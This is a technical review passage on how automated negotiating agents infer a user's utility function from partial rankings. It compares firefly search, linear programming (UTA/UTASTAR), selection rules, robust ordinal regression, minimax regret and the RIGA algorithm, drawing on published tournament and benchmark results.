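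The earlier version of the paper reported a similar test with cuckoo search in three domains. It plotted the Spearman correlation with the given ranking next to the correlation with the user's true order of all the outcomes. In Party, the largest domain with 3,072 outcomes, the correlation with the true order was above 0.5 when the agent had seen only 3 per cent of them. If utilities follow roughly a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means about two thirds of all pairs are in the right order, compared with half for guessing. Bagga and colleagues nevertheless took this as a sign that the agent could build accurate models under high uncertainty.

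### What the agent earned

A fitted function is useful only if it leads to good deals. ANESIA compares the estimated utility of each incoming offer with a threshold that a neural network adjusts during the negotiation. It also uses the estimate, together with a model of the other party's preferences, to look for offers that neither side could improve on without making the other worse off. Because of the threshold, errors in the estimated utility values can lead ANESIA to accept a bad offer or reject a good one, even when the estimated order is right.

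Bagga and colleagues tested the complete agent, ANESIA, in tournaments against agents from earlier ANAC competitions. Its agreements were worth 0.95 to its user on average, but it reached agreement in only 51 per cent of its negotiations. Over all negotiations, including the failures, it averaged 0.66, while the rival agent FSEGA2019 averaged 0.74. Agreements contributed about 0.48 of ANESIA's 0.66, and the rest came from the fallback value an agent receives without a deal.

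Results varied widely between domains, even when the agent had a ranking of 5 per cent of the outcomes in each. In the Fitness domain, ANESIA always reached agreement, and its deals were worth 1.0. In the Energy domain, its deals were worth 0.97, but it reached agreement in only 15 per cent of negotiations and averaged 0.57 across all negotiations. FSEGA2019 also did poorly in Energy, reaching agreement in 24 per cent of negotiations and averaging 0.60.

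Which average to use depends on what the user wants from the agent. Someone who can easily try another seller may be happy with an agent that makes few but excellent deals, while someone who needs a laptop this week will care more about the overall average. The earlier version of the paper compared agents only by their utility in successful negotiations, which favours agents that refuse all but the best offers. In that version, Bagga and colleagues noted that their agent had become "picky" and suggested changing its reward to give more weight to reaching agreement.

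The low rate of agreement probably says more about ANESIA's bargaining than about stochastic search. In another tournament, ANESIA faced AgentGG, KakeSoba and SAGA. These are the results from the Laptop domain with the longer of the two rankings:

| Agent | Utility when it agreed | Share of negotiations with agreement | Utility over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANESIA | 0.95 | 52% | 0.50 |
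| AgentGG | 0.94 | 76% | 0.72 |
| KakeSoba | 0.89 | 87% | 0.77 |
| SAGA | 0.82 | 89% | 0.73 |

KakeSoba and SAGA also fit one function by search, and both did much better than ANESIA overall because they reached agreements far more often. The agents differ in their tactics, opponent models and user models, so the tournament cannot show how much any one part contributed.

Ranking more outcomes did not reliably improve results. Between the 5 and 10 per cent rankings, ANESIA's overall utility fell from 0.69 to 0.62 in the Airport domain, from 0.74 to 0.54 in Camera and from 0.57 to 0.39 in Energy, but rose from 0.65 to 0.76 in Grocery. FSEGA2019's overall utility also fell by 0.03 or 0.04 in all four domains, so at least part of ANESIA's decline may be unrelated to its user model, including the model's larger cardinal errors.

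ANESIA's training also used the users' true preferences, which an agent with a real user would lack. Its strategy has adjustable parameters, such as which tactic to use in each phase of a negotiation and for how long. Bagga and colleagues ran simulated negotiations and kept the parameters that gave the highest average true utility, which they could calculate only because they had written the users' preferences themselves. They also trained the threshold network at first on negotiations in which the agents knew their users' preferences with certainty. A developer could train a strategy on simulated users in the same way and then give it to a real user, who would have to supply only a ranking. The strategy would work well only if the simulated users were similar enough to the real one.

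## Solving for the fit exactly, and when random search is needed

If utility is additive, an agent can find a function that fits the user's ranking without random search. Each comparison gives a linear inequality, so finding a compatible function is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly or prove has no solution. By contrast, if a random search such as the firefly algorithm stops at a correlation of 0.98, the agent can't tell whether a compatible function exists.

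The method is older than automated negotiation. According to Tsimpoukis and colleagues, Srinivasan and Shocker used linear programming in 1973 to estimate attribute weights from pairwise comparisons, but their method needed the score of every attribute value in advance. In 1982, Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos published UTA, short for *utilités additives*, which infers the scores as well. Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei (2024) report in *Best-Worst Disaggregation* that analysts have since used UTA methods in areas including venture capital, country risk and portfolio management.

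UTA handles a numerical issue such as price by choosing a few points on the scale, treating the score at each as an unknown, and drawing straight lines between them. If €600 scores 0.30 and €800 scores 0.10, then €700 scores 0.20. The analyst must also know which direction is better, so that the score can only fall as the price rises. In 2018, Tsimpoukis and colleagues adapted the approach to negotiating agents, which often deal with issues whose values have no natural order.

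### The linear program

The unknowns in Tsimpoukis and colleagues' program are the weighted scores. Write φᵢ(x) for the weighted score of value x on issue i, which is wᵢ × vᵢ(x). The utility U of an outcome is the sum of its weighted scores, and the program is:

minimise the sum of z over all the user's comparisons, subject to

- U(preferred outcome) − U(other outcome) + z ≥ 0, for each comparison
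- z ≥ 0, for each comparison
- φᵢ(x) ≥ 0, for each value of each issue
- U(best outcome) = 1

Each comparison has its own z, called a slack variable, which measures how badly the function gets that comparison wrong. If the function rates the preferred outcome 0.05 below the other, z must be at least 0.05. When the slacks add up to zero, the function contradicts none of the user's answers.

Without the last constraint, the program has a useless solution in which every weighted score is zero, so every outcome is worth zero and no comparison is violated. Tsimpoukis and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming that the user has also told the agent which outcome is best, and fixing that outcome's utility at 1. A user with an additive utility function could work out the best outcome one issue at a time, but a ranking of random outcomes does not contain this information.

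The program as printed still allows a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. If every value of one issue has a weighted score of 1 and every other weighted score is 0, then every outcome, including the best one, is worth exactly 1, and all the slacks are zero. Tsimpoukis and colleagues' solver evidently did not return this function, since their estimates ranked outcomes well.

UTASTAR, a later variant of UTA, closes the loophole. In the version that Brunelli and colleagues set out, a preferred outcome must beat the other by at least a small positive amount δ. The worst value on each issue scores 0, and the scores of the best values on all the issues add up to 1. UTASTAR also gives each ranked outcome two error terms, one for overestimating it and one for underestimating it.

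The required gap also helps detect mistakes. Tsimpoukis and colleagues suggest that non-zero slacks can pinpoint errors in the user's judgment. Suppose a user in the laptop example ranks D and W together first, P and W together second, P alone third and D alone fourth. The first comparison implies that d is larger than p, and the last implies the opposite. Without a required gap, setting p equal to d satisfies both with zero slack, so the conflict goes undetected. With a gap of 0.1, the slacks add up to at least 0.2, which reveals the conflict. They don't show which comparison is mistaken, because the program can put the whole 0.2 on either one or split it between them without changing the total.

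When no compatible function exists, the linear program and the searches in the previous section also stop solving the same problem. The linear program minimises the total shortfall in utility, while ANESIA maximises rank correlation. Finding the smallest set of answers to discard is a third problem. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025) point to an integer programming method for identifying the answers that cause an inconsistency in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*. Integer programs are generally harder to solve than linear ones, but they can also be solved exactly.

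### Tests in a simulated energy market

Tsimpoukis and colleagues tested the linear program in their simulated energy cooperative. In the five-issue version, about 50 ranked outcomes out of 7,203 (less than 1 per cent) were enough to bring the Spearman correlation with the user's full order close to 1. This version has four issues with seven values each and one with three, so the program has 31 unknown weighted scores. The three-issue version has 17 unknowns and 147 outcomes. The five-issue version did not need many more comparisons because it has fewer than twice as many unknowns, even though it has 49 times as many outcomes.

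It isn't fair to compare this result with ANESIA's lower ordinal accuracy of 0.63 to 0.90, because the two tests used different domains and users, and ANESIA was not given the best outcome.

In a second test, Tsimpoukis and colleagues had an agent that quickly lowers its demands bargain for 180 rounds against an opponent that never accepted anything. They compared the utility the agent aimed for in each round with what it would have aimed for if it had known the user's real preferences. With 50 comparisons, the differences over all rounds totaled 0.120 for the linear program and 2.564 for a simple baseline. The baseline gives points to every value in a ranked outcome, with more points for higher-ranked outcomes, and ignores how important each issue is.

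The linear program was clearly the better estimator, but the baseline was also close. Averaged over 180 rounds, the differences were about 0.0007 for the linear program and 0.014 for the baseline. The opponent never agreed to anything in this test, so the test can't support Tsimpoukis and colleagues' conclusion that their agent's agreements were as good as those of an agent with full information.

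Tsimpoukis and colleagues gave the agent the true issue scores but no comparisons, and set all five weights to 0.2. The correlation with the user's order was already above 0.7. High accuracy when only the weights are unknown is therefore partly due to the scores the agent was given.

### Many exact solutions

Solving the program exactly does not settle which compatible function the agent should use, because they all have zero slack and the program rates them equally. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, stops at a corner of the feasible region. In the laptop example without a required gap, P alone wins at one corner, D and W together win at another, and the two deals tie at the third. What the agent buys may therefore depend on which corner the solver stops at.

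Decision analysts usually deal with this by adding a rule that selects one function to represent the rest. One common rule maximises the smallest gap between ranked outcomes, so that the function reproduces the user's answers as clearly as possible. In the laptop example, the gaps are p − d and d − w. Maximising the smaller of them gives the weights (2/3, 1/3, 0) and a gap of 1/3, and the agent buys P alone.

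This solution gives the warranty no weight. An analyst who finds that implausible could also require w to be at least as large as the gap. The weights then become (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), with a gap of 1/6, and the two deals tie exactly. Both versions fit the ranking perfectly and sound reasonable, but only the first determines which deal the agent should buy.

Other selection rules give other answers:

| Rule for choosing among compatible weights | (p, d, w), approximately | Choice |
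|---|---|---|
| Largest smallest gap | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | P alone |
| The same, with w also at least the gap | (0.50, 0.33, 0.17) | Tie |
| Centre of the largest circle that fits in the region | (0.54, 0.33, 0.12) | P alone |
| Average of all compatible weights | (0.61, 0.28, 0.11) | P alone |
| Weights as equal as the ranking allows | just off (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | D and W |

UTASTAR finds the compatible functions that give each issue its largest and smallest possible weight, then averages them. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016) notes that UTASTAR does not formally define a representative function, although its result tends to lie in the middle of the compatible set.

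In the laptop example, the procedure averages six solutions, but one of them is not unique because many compatible weights have w = 0, the smallest possible value. If the solver returns (1, 0, 0) for that solution, the average is about (0.69, 0.19, 0.11). If it returns (1/2, 1/2, 0), the average is about (0.61, 0.28, 0.11). The agent chooses P alone with either average but values it differently, which could matter if it is deciding whether to walk away.

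A single function still has practical advantages. Brunelli and colleagues say that a range of models can feel abstract to people who want an answer they can act on. A user can also look at one set of weights and object to it, but not if the agent buys without showing the user its weights.

### How much the selection rule matters

*Selection of a representative sorting model in a preference disaggregation setting* (Wójcik, Kadziński and Ciomek, 2022) compared sixteen ways of choosing one function. The task was sorting, in which the user assigns example options to ordered classes and the program infers where the rest belong. For example, a negotiating agent might sort offers into "refuse", "consider" and "accept". The model is an additive utility function plus a threshold between each pair of neighbouring classes.

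Wójcik and colleagues generated 19,200 problems using simulated users with additive preferences. The problems had three to nine issues, two to five classes and three to ten examples per class. All sixteen rules reproduced every example, so any difference in accuracy on new options came from how each rule chose among functions that fitted equally well.

Average accuracy on new options ranged from 0.675 to 0.831 across the rules. The best rule picks the analytic centre, the point that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the slacks, which keeps it away from all the constraints. Here, a slack is the amount by which a function satisfies a constraint, unlike the error terms in the linear program. For the laptop triangle, the analytic centre coincides with the average of all compatible weights. An average of 10,000 sampled functions scored 0.813, the centre of the largest ball that fits in the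 region scored 0.810, and maximising the smallest gap scored 0.790. The worst two rules made the total utility of the examples as high or as low as possible, which pushes the function to an extreme.

The choice of rule mattered most when there were few examples. The best and worst rules scored 0.771 and 0.586 with three examples per class, and 0.879 and 0.755 with ten. An agent with a short ranking is closer to the three-example case, although it has a ranking rather than class labels. Wójcik and colleagues leave the same comparison for rankings to future work.

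UTASTAR's way of averaging did well only in simple cases. Its sorting version reached 0.850, close to the best rule's 0.870, when the score on each issue was a straight line. When the score on each issue was six points joined by straight lines, it reached 0.703 and the best rule reached 0.806. The procedure controls the total weight of each issue but not the shape of the scores between the endpoints.

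Wójcik and colleagues also worked through an example with 30 European cities rated on carbon dioxide emissions, energy, water, and waste and land use. A simulated user sorted nine of them into three classes. The user's true weights were about 0.07, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.29, but three of the rules chose functions that put practically all the weight on a single criterion, two on water and one on waste and land use. All three functions still reproduced the user's nine classifications. The one that relied on waste and land use also classified 20 of the other 21 cities correctly, as many as any rule did.

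That function would be useless in a negotiation. It gave all nine cities on which the rules disagreed a utility that rounds to 1.0000, and the thresholds between classes were a few millionths apart. An agent using it to compare an offer with a fallback worth 0.5 would accept almost anything in the upper classes. Accuracy in sorting, like Spearman correlation, is weak evidence that the utilities themselves are right.

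### Preferring simple functions

Another way to choose is to prefer the simplest function that fits. Machine learning researchers call this regularisation. They add a penalty for complexity to the objective so that the model does not fit accidents in the examples. Zhou and colleagues penalise the number of issues the function uses and how far its scores depart from straight lines. A setting they call p (unrelated to the laptop's price weight) determines how much straightness counts relative to using few issues.

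They tried this on a hypothetical choice among ten suppliers rated on ten environmental and commercial issues, with eight comparisons from an expert. These settings all reproduced the eight comparisons:

| Setting | Issues used | Top three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2, 5, 4 |
| 100 | 3 | 2, 5, 1 |
| 200 | 4 | 5, 1, 2 |

Zhou and colleagues consider the differences minor because the same four suppliers always come out on top. A company that needs a shortlist might agree, but for an agent that has to pick one supplier, the choice depends on the setting. Supplier 2 comes first in two of the three rankings but does not appear in any of the expert's eight comparisons, so the method infers its rank entirely from comparisons of other suppliers.

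The expert's answers did not even determine which issues mattered. With five segments per issue, Zhou and colleagues found 17 different sets of issues that could each explain all eight comparisons, but not if any issue were dropped from the set. No issue appeared in all 17 sets.

The example doesn't show whether simpler functions are more accurate, because it has no known true function to compare them with. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which a complexity penalty improved a sorting method. Wójcik and colleagues tested one form of simplicity, a rule that makes the scores as straight as possible. On problems where the scores could bend, it was about 71 per cent accurate, compared with 81 to 82 per cent for the analytic centre. But the simulated users' functions were random, so straight lines weren't especially likely. Simplicity should help more if real users' preferences tend to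 be simple.

### Whether the search method matters

The 2019 negotiation competition is the best-known test of agents that use different estimation methods. Twenty-one agents took part, and each negotiated with all the others five times in every scenario. Aydoğan and colleagues report each agent's own average utility and the average product of the two sides' utilities, which rewards deals that are good for both. The previous section describes the estimation methods in this table.

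| Agent | Estimation method | Own utility (place) | Product (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGG | Frequency counting | 0.757 (1st) | 0.540 (5th) |
| KakeSoba | Tabu search | 0.743 (2nd) | 0.526 (7th) |
| SAGA | Genetic algorithm | 0.732 (3rd) | 0.542 (4th) |
| winkyAgent | Gradient descent | 0.709 (7th) | 0.563 (1st) |

AgentGG, which estimates by counting, came first on own utility, which is surprising if better optimisation leads to better deals. In the energy market, a simple counting rule was a much worse estimator than the linear program. AgentGG may have used a better counting rule, or its estimates may have been worse than its rivals' but good enough for the task. It may also have won because it bargained well. As in ANESIA's tournaments, the results do not separate the effect of the estimation method from that of the rest of the agent. The ranking also depends on the measure, and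 winkyAgent was seventh on own utility but first on the other measure.

Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that agents can reconstruct enough of the true utility function from a partial ranking. The scores support that, because several quite different methods led to good deals. But the difference of 0.025 between first and third place is too small, given everything else that varied, to justify ranking the methods.

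Linear programming has a strong mathematical case when utility is additive and the user's answers are consistent. It is guaranteed to find a compatible function, and the developer can state the rule that picks it. Random search also picks a function, but by a rule that few developers could write down. Even so, it may do as well for the user as the best rules in the sorting comparison if it reliably reproduces the ranking and happens to end near the middle of the compatible region.

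### Where search earns its place

Linear programming can handle more than the plain additive formula, because it needs utility to be linear only in the unknown numbers, not in the issues themselves. A developer can model the buyer who cares about the brand only when the machine is expensive by adding an unknown bonus for each combination of brand and high price. Each bonus is one more term in the sum, so the problem is still a linear program. Zhou and colleagues describe an extension of UTA by Greco and others that adds positive and negative terms for interactions between issues. The difficulty is the number of terms, since ten yes/no issues have 45 pairs but 1,024 possible combinations, and a short ranking gives little information about most of them.

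Linear programming can handle issues where the best value lies somewhere in the middle, though these once seemed to require search. For example, a user may want delivery neither too early nor too late. If the agent doesn't know which date is best, it can't write the requirement that the best values add up to 1 as a single linear equation. Zhou and colleagues cite an evolutionary method that Doumpos developed for such preferences, and a later linear programming method by Ghaderi and others that first finds a function without fixing its scale and then rescales it while preserving the order. Tsimpoukis and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for the best outcome, so the agent knows where each issue peaks.

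Thresholds don't necessarily require search either. In Wójcik and colleagues' additive sorting model, the thresholds between classes are additional unknowns in the linear constraints. A rule such as "accept a deal if it meets the minimum on at least three of the five issues" is harder to learn, because both the minimums and the set of issues that count have to be inferred. A small change to a minimum usually has no effect, but occasionally it moves an example into a different class. Random search can handle these jumps, but so can some exact methods. Wójcik and colleagues cite work by Belahcene and others that turns learning sorting rules without trade-offs into a logic problem for a satisfiability solver.

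*Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists* (Moussa and Liu, 2019) provides the most direct test of exact solving against random search. A lexicographic list ranks two outcomes by the most important issue and uses the next issue only to break a tie. A car buyer with the list "body type, make, colour" who prefers sedans will take any sedan over any truck, whatever their make or colour. Finding the list that agrees with the most examples is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of issues grows.

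Moussa and Liu's exact method uses dynamic programming, which solves the problem for small sets of issues and reuses the answers for larger ones. With ten issues, it considers 1,024 sets instead of about 3.6 million orders of importance. Their genetic algorithm starts with 100 random lists. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the best 50 and produces new ones by shuffling the order of the issues or of the values within an issue.

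The tests used a hidden list over ten issues, with five values each, to generate between a thousand and a million comparisons, and deliberately reversed 15 per cent of them. The exact method was more accurate than the genetic algorithm on new comparisons, though by no more than 1 per cent. It was also faster at every size, because the genetic algorithm had to re-evaluate its lists in each generation. With ten issues, the exact method was therefore the better choice, even though the problem is NP-hard.

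Having more issues should favor the genetic algorithm. With thirty issues, the exact method has to store a result for each of more than a billion subsets, while the genetic algorithm only has to handle longer lists. Moussa and Liu did not test problems of that size or short rankings. Even their smallest experiment used far more comparisons than a person would make before buying a laptop.

The problem is hard when the answers contain mistakes and the agent insists on the best possible lexicographic list. Any complete lexicographic list over a finite set of outcomes can be written as an additive function with steeply falling weights. In the laptop example, weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 put price first, delivery second and warranty third. If a user ranks outcomes by such a list and makes no mistakes, the linear program will find an additive function that fits the answers.

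Search is most useful when the form of the function is unknown. A utility function written as program code might give a deal zero if the price is above some limit and there is no warranty, and otherwise add up the scores. Another candidate might have no limit, or three limits that depend on one another. No fixed list of unknown numbers covers all such programs, so there is no single linear program to solve. A population-based search can still copy, combine and change pieces of code, and score each version by running it on the user's ranked outcomes.

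Even then, once the code's conditions and limits are fixed, the remaining scores may enter the utility linearly, in which case a linear program can find them. With one unknown price limit and 20 possible values, the agent could solve 20 linear programs. With five such limits, there are 3.2 million combinations, so it makes sense to search over the limits and solve for the scores. But as the agent gets more freedom to write rules, more rules will fit a short ranking, and choosing among them becomes harder than with additive functions.

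### A fair comparison

Researchers could test whether the search method matters by changing only the estimator. The same bargaining agent would face the same opponents, using the same rankings from simulated users whose true utilities they know. It would estimate those utilities by firefly search, a genetic algorithm, tabu search, counting, or linear programming with several selection rules. Either all the methods would be given the user's best outcome or none would, since that information alone may explain part of the linear program's success.

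The experiment should also include an estimator that draws one function at random from the compatible region. If firefly search did no better, its movements after finding a fit would add nothing. If it did worse, the researchers could check whether it had failed to reproduce the ranking or had reproduced it with an extreme function. Running each search many times on the same ranking would show how often the agent's choice depended on the random numbers.

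The researchers would need to measure how accurately each method orders the unranked outcomes, how large the error in its utilities is, and how valuable the resulting deals are to the user, because a method can do well on one measure and badly on another. They should repeat the test with rankings that contain mistakes and with users whose preferences are not additive, because a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed in those cases. If the methods still led to equally valuable deals, developers could choose the most convenient one. If the analytic centre led to better deals than both random search and an arbitrary corner of the linear program, then how a method chooses among the utility functions that fit would matter more than whether its solver is exact.

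## Keeping every utility function that fits and guarding against the worst

When a solver or selection rule picks the one utility function an agent acts on, part of the decision comes from the program, and the user cannot see which part. Greco and colleagues avoid this by keeping every compatible function. Their method, robust ordinal regression, separates conclusions that follow from the user's answers and the assumed form of utility from conclusions that depend on which function the agent picked.

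An agent can act immediately on anything that all the compatible utility functions agree on. Where they disagree, it needs a rule for choosing an option without picking one of the functions. A common rule limits the most the user could lose.

### Necessary and possible preference

One outcome is necessarily preferred to another if every compatible function rates it at least as high, and possibly preferred if at least one does. In the laptop example, P and W together are necessarily preferred to D alone.

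There are infinitely many compatible functions, so the agent cannot check them one at a time. Corrente and colleagues instead use a linear program to look for a function that disagrees. To test whether outcome a is necessarily preferred to outcome b, they maximise a number ε subject to

- U(b) ≥ U(a) + ε
- U(preferred outcome) ≥ U(other outcome) + ε, for each of the user's comparisons
- the constraints of the assumed form, such as weights that are non-negative and sum to 1

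If the largest ε is positive, some compatible function rates b strictly above a, so a is not necessarily preferred. If the largest ε is zero or negative, or the program has no solution, no such function exists and a is necessarily preferred. The test for possible preference replaces the first line with U(a) ≥ U(b), and a positive ε then means a is possibly preferred.

For P alone against D and W together, the program finds the weights (4/9, 3/9, 2/9), with ε equal to 1/9. These weights fit the user's ranking and make D and W together worth 5/9 and P alone worth 4/9. In the opposite direction, the program finds (2/3, 1/3, 0), with ε equal to 1/3. So each deal is possibly preferred to the other, and neither is necessarily preferred. The agent could show the user both sets of weights to explain why it cannot decide. In each of the other 27 pairs, one deal is necessarily preferred.

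If a is necessarily preferred to b and b to c, then a is necessarily preferred to c, but possible preferences can't be chained this way. Before the user ranks anything, D alone might be better than P alone, and P alone might be better than D and W together, but D alone is never better than D and W together. An agent that switched whenever another deal might be better could go from D and W to P, and then to D, ending up with a deal that is no better than its first under any weights and usually worse.

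Testing every pair in both directions takes 56 linear programs for the eight laptop deals and about 52 million for an energy contract with 7,203 outcomes. An agent with only a few offers to compare can test just those.

### The largest possible loss

Necessary preference does not tell the agent which laptop to buy. Minimax regret does, by measuring how much the user could lose with each choice. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues applied the rule to uncertain utilities in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006). Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023), in *RIGA*, define it in three steps, which look like this when higher utility is better:

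- The pairwise regret of x against y is the largest value of U(y) − U(x) over all compatible functions.
- The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any available outcome.
- The minimax-regret choice is the available outcome with the smallest maximum regret.

Each pairwise regret is a linear program over the same region as before, and its solution lies at a corner of the region. The laptop region has three corners, so the calculation fits in a table:

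| Corner (p, d, w) | P alone | D and W | Loss from choosing P | Loss from choosing D and W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Choosing P risks a loss of at most 1/3, while choosing D and W risks a loss of up to 1, so the agent buys P alone. (The user's ranking was strict, so the true weights can come as close as we like to these corners without reaching them.)

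The agent can use the same calculation to decide whether to walk away, even though it does not know what P alone is worth. If walking away is worth 0.5, the user could lose at most 0.5 by doing so, which happens if P alone is worth 1. Buying P still risks a loss of only 1/3, so the agent buys. It should walk away only if doing so is worth more than 2/3, the midpoint of the range of possible values for P alone.

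Minimax regret tends to favour compromises. Toffano (2020), in *Evaluating Sets of Multi-Attribute Alternatives with Uncertain Preferences*, plots three options that score (2, 8), (8, 2) and (6, 6) on two criteria. With the weights completely unknown, either lopsided option could score 6 points below the best option, and the balanced one at most 2 points below. If the balanced option scored only 4.9 on each criterion, it would not be the best under any weights, so an agent that optimises a single fitted function would never choose it. Minimax regret would still select it, because its maximum regret would be only 3.1. Whether that is a fault in the rule depends on how bad a large loss would be for the user.

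More strangely, an offer the agent rejects can change its choice between two others. Suppose two offers score (6, 3) and (3, 5). Their maximum regrets are 2 and 3, so the agent takes the first. If a third offer scoring (0, 8) arrives, the maximum regrets become 5, 3 and 6, and the agent takes the second. This could look erratic in a negotiation, where offers come and go, but a defender of the rule would answer that the new offer changed what the user might miss out on.

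### How RIGA searches and asks questions

Finding the minimax-regret choice requires comparing the available outcomes with one another, which is impractical when there are too many to list. For example, a delivery company that cares about time, cost and distance has an enormous number of possible routes through 50 cities. *An Interactive Regret-Based Genetic Algorithm for Solving Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2020) presents an algorithm called RIGA for such problems.

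Each member of RIGA's population is a set of weights paired with the best route for those weights, or a nearly optimal one. The algorithm mixes and changes the weights, and an ordinary route-planning program finds the routes. It works as follows:

1. Start with the corners of the region of compatible weights, and find a route for each.
2. Create new weights by taking a random average of two existing sets and sometimes adding a random change to one of the numbers. Find a route for each new set.
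3. Calculate the minimax regret among the routes in the population. If it is above a chosen tolerance, ask the user to compare the route with the smallest maximum regret and the rival that could cause that regret. Use the answer to shrink the region of compatible weights, and repeat this step until the regret is within the tolerance.
4. Keep the route with the smallest maximum regret and the few routes whose costs are most similar to it, along with their weights. Return to step 2.
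5. After a fixed number of generations, return a route with the smallest maximum regret in the population.

ANESIA's fireflies converge on one good answer, whereas RIGA uses its population to find routes that different compatible users would want, so that the questions can eliminate the wrong ones. A random change in step 2 can move weights outside the compatible region, and step 4 selects by route without checking the weights. In the 2023 paper's worked example, the algorithm keeps a set of weights that the user's second answer ruled out. This does not affect the regret calculation, which uses only weights that fit all the answers.

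The 2020 paper works through an example with six cities, three costs and a simulated user whose hidden weights are (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). The corners of the region give routes with costs of (23, 34, 26), (20, 30, 31) and (17, 34, 34). Mixing and changing weights then gives (0.05, 0.45, 0.50), for which the best route costs (21, 32, 27). The user prefers the first route to the second and to the third, and Benabbou and colleagues report that these two answers reduce the regret to zero.

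This is inconsistent with the paper's own numbers. The weights (0.05, 0.45, 0.50) fit both answers but give the fourth route a better score than the first (28.95 against 29.45, where lower is better), so the algorithm should have asked a third question. The first route is still the user's best, but only narrowly, at 26.2 against 26.3.

### How well RIGA performed

Benabbou and colleagues compared RIGA with four other methods on two kinds of problem. In the knapsack problem, the program fills a bag that holds 50 of 100 items, each with a value on every objective. In the travelling salesman problem, it plans a route through 50 cities. NEMO is a genetic algorithm that evolves the solutions themselves. IEEP is an exact method that works from the corners of the compatible region. The two-phase method first lists good trade-offs and then asks the user about them, and interactive local search improves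 one solution step by step. These are the averages over 50 runs with six objectives, when the user's preferences were a weighted sum:

| Method | Knapsack: questions | Error | Seconds | Routes: questions | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGA | 14.1 | 0.71% | 0.4 | 24.0 | 0.33% | 12 |
| NEMO | 15.0 | 1.86% | 5.6 | 20.0 | 9.50% | 149 |
| IEEP | 25.1 | 0.19% | 27 | 23.4 | 0.21% | 173 |
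| Two-phase | 32.7 | 0.19% | 372 | 31.1 | 2.37% | 485 |
| Local search | 52.7 | 0.09% | 600 | 34.1 | 1.69% | 29 |

The error is how far the chosen solution was from the best one under the user's hidden weights. Benabbou and colleagues claim in their abstract that RIGA does better than existing methods on time, number of questions and error, but three of the four methods they compared it with had smaller errors on the knapsack problem. RIGA's clearest advantage is speed. It also asked few questions, partly because they let it stop before the regret reached zero. With five objectives, raising the regret tolerance from 0 to 0.5 cut the questions on the knapsack problem from 43 to 13 and increased the error from 0.09 to 0.44 per cent.

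On routes through 300 cities, the 2020 version used 18 to 26 questions, depending on the number of objectives. It took between two and three and a half minutes, with errors of 0.04 to 1.97 per cent. A variant that mixed the routes instead of the weights had errors of about 20 per cent. It used no more than five questions on average, because most of its routes were so clearly better or worse than one another that the user didn't need to compare them. This is strong evidence for evolving the weights on problems like these, where a good route-planning program can find a route once the weights are set.

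The results are less informative about real users because the simulated user never made a mistake and always had preferences of the assumed form. Benabbou and colleagues acknowledge that RIGA has no theoretical guarantee on the quality of its answer. Even if the minimax regret in the final population is zero, the user might prefer a route that the search never found. RIGA also needs someone to answer questions, whereas ANESIA uses one ranking that the user provides in advance.

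### Extreme weights

Critics of minimax regret can object that its decisions depend on implausible users. In the laptop example, choosing D and W risks a loss of 1 only if the user cares about nothing but price. Suppose the developer thinks this unrealistic and gives every issue a weight of at least 0.2. The weight on price is then at most 0.6, so choosing D and W risks a loss of only 0.2. Choosing P still risks 1/3, so the agent now buys the laptop with D and W. It does so whenever the minimum weight exceeds 1/6, which means the choice depends on a number that the developer supplied, not the user.

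The problem is worse when the agent does not know the issue scores. In *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding*, Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2021) give an example in which ten countries are rated from 0 to 10 on five aspects of democracy and an analyst provides three comparisons. One utility function compatible with these comparisons puts more than 99.9 per cent of the total value on the step from 9.17 to 9.58 in the rating for elections. Only Taiwan is above that step, so the function gives Taiwan 0.9996 and Japan 0.0008. Another compatible function could do the same for Japan, the only country with a top rating for political culture. Choosing either country therefore risks a loss of nearly 1, and minimax regret gives almost no basis for deciding between them.

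A supporter can reply that these functions do fit the user's answers, and that a developer who finds them absurd can exclude them openly by setting a minimum weight or limiting how steeply a score may rise. Using a rule to select one function involves a similar judgement, but less visibly. However, a developer can exclude too much. In the democracy example, no set of weights could reproduce all three of the analyst's comparisons if the scores had to rise in straight lines. The developer could instead keep the extreme functions but give them little probability.

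### Too few necessary preferences

After only a few comparisons, the necessary relation may contain little more than what was already obvious. The ten countries form 45 pairs. In 16 of them, one country is rated at least as high as the other on every aspect, and the analyst compared three more. Robust ordinal regression adds only three pairs and leaves 23 undecided. The three added pairs follow from chaining alone, so assuming additivity added no pairs. For example, Taiwan is rated at least as high as the Philippines on every aspect, and the analyst prefers the Philippines to Papua New Guinea, so Taiwan comes above Papua New Guinea. The laptop agent could settle a much larger share of its pairs because it knew the issue scores.

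The best reply is that the undecided pairs are useful information. An agent that fitted one function would have ranked all ten countries without showing that the user's examples left half of the comparisons unsettled. Minimax regret can also pick an option when none is necessarily preferred to the rest, although extreme functions may make it a weak guide.

Keeping all the functions doesn't require showing them all to the user. Arcidiacono and colleagues find that three functions are enough to represent the results for the ten countries. All three agree on every necessary preference, and in each undecided pair, each country ranks higher under at least one of them. Only one of the three puts Malaysia above Singapore, and it does so entirely because Malaysia does better on political participation. The analyst can then consider whether that is a good enough reason.

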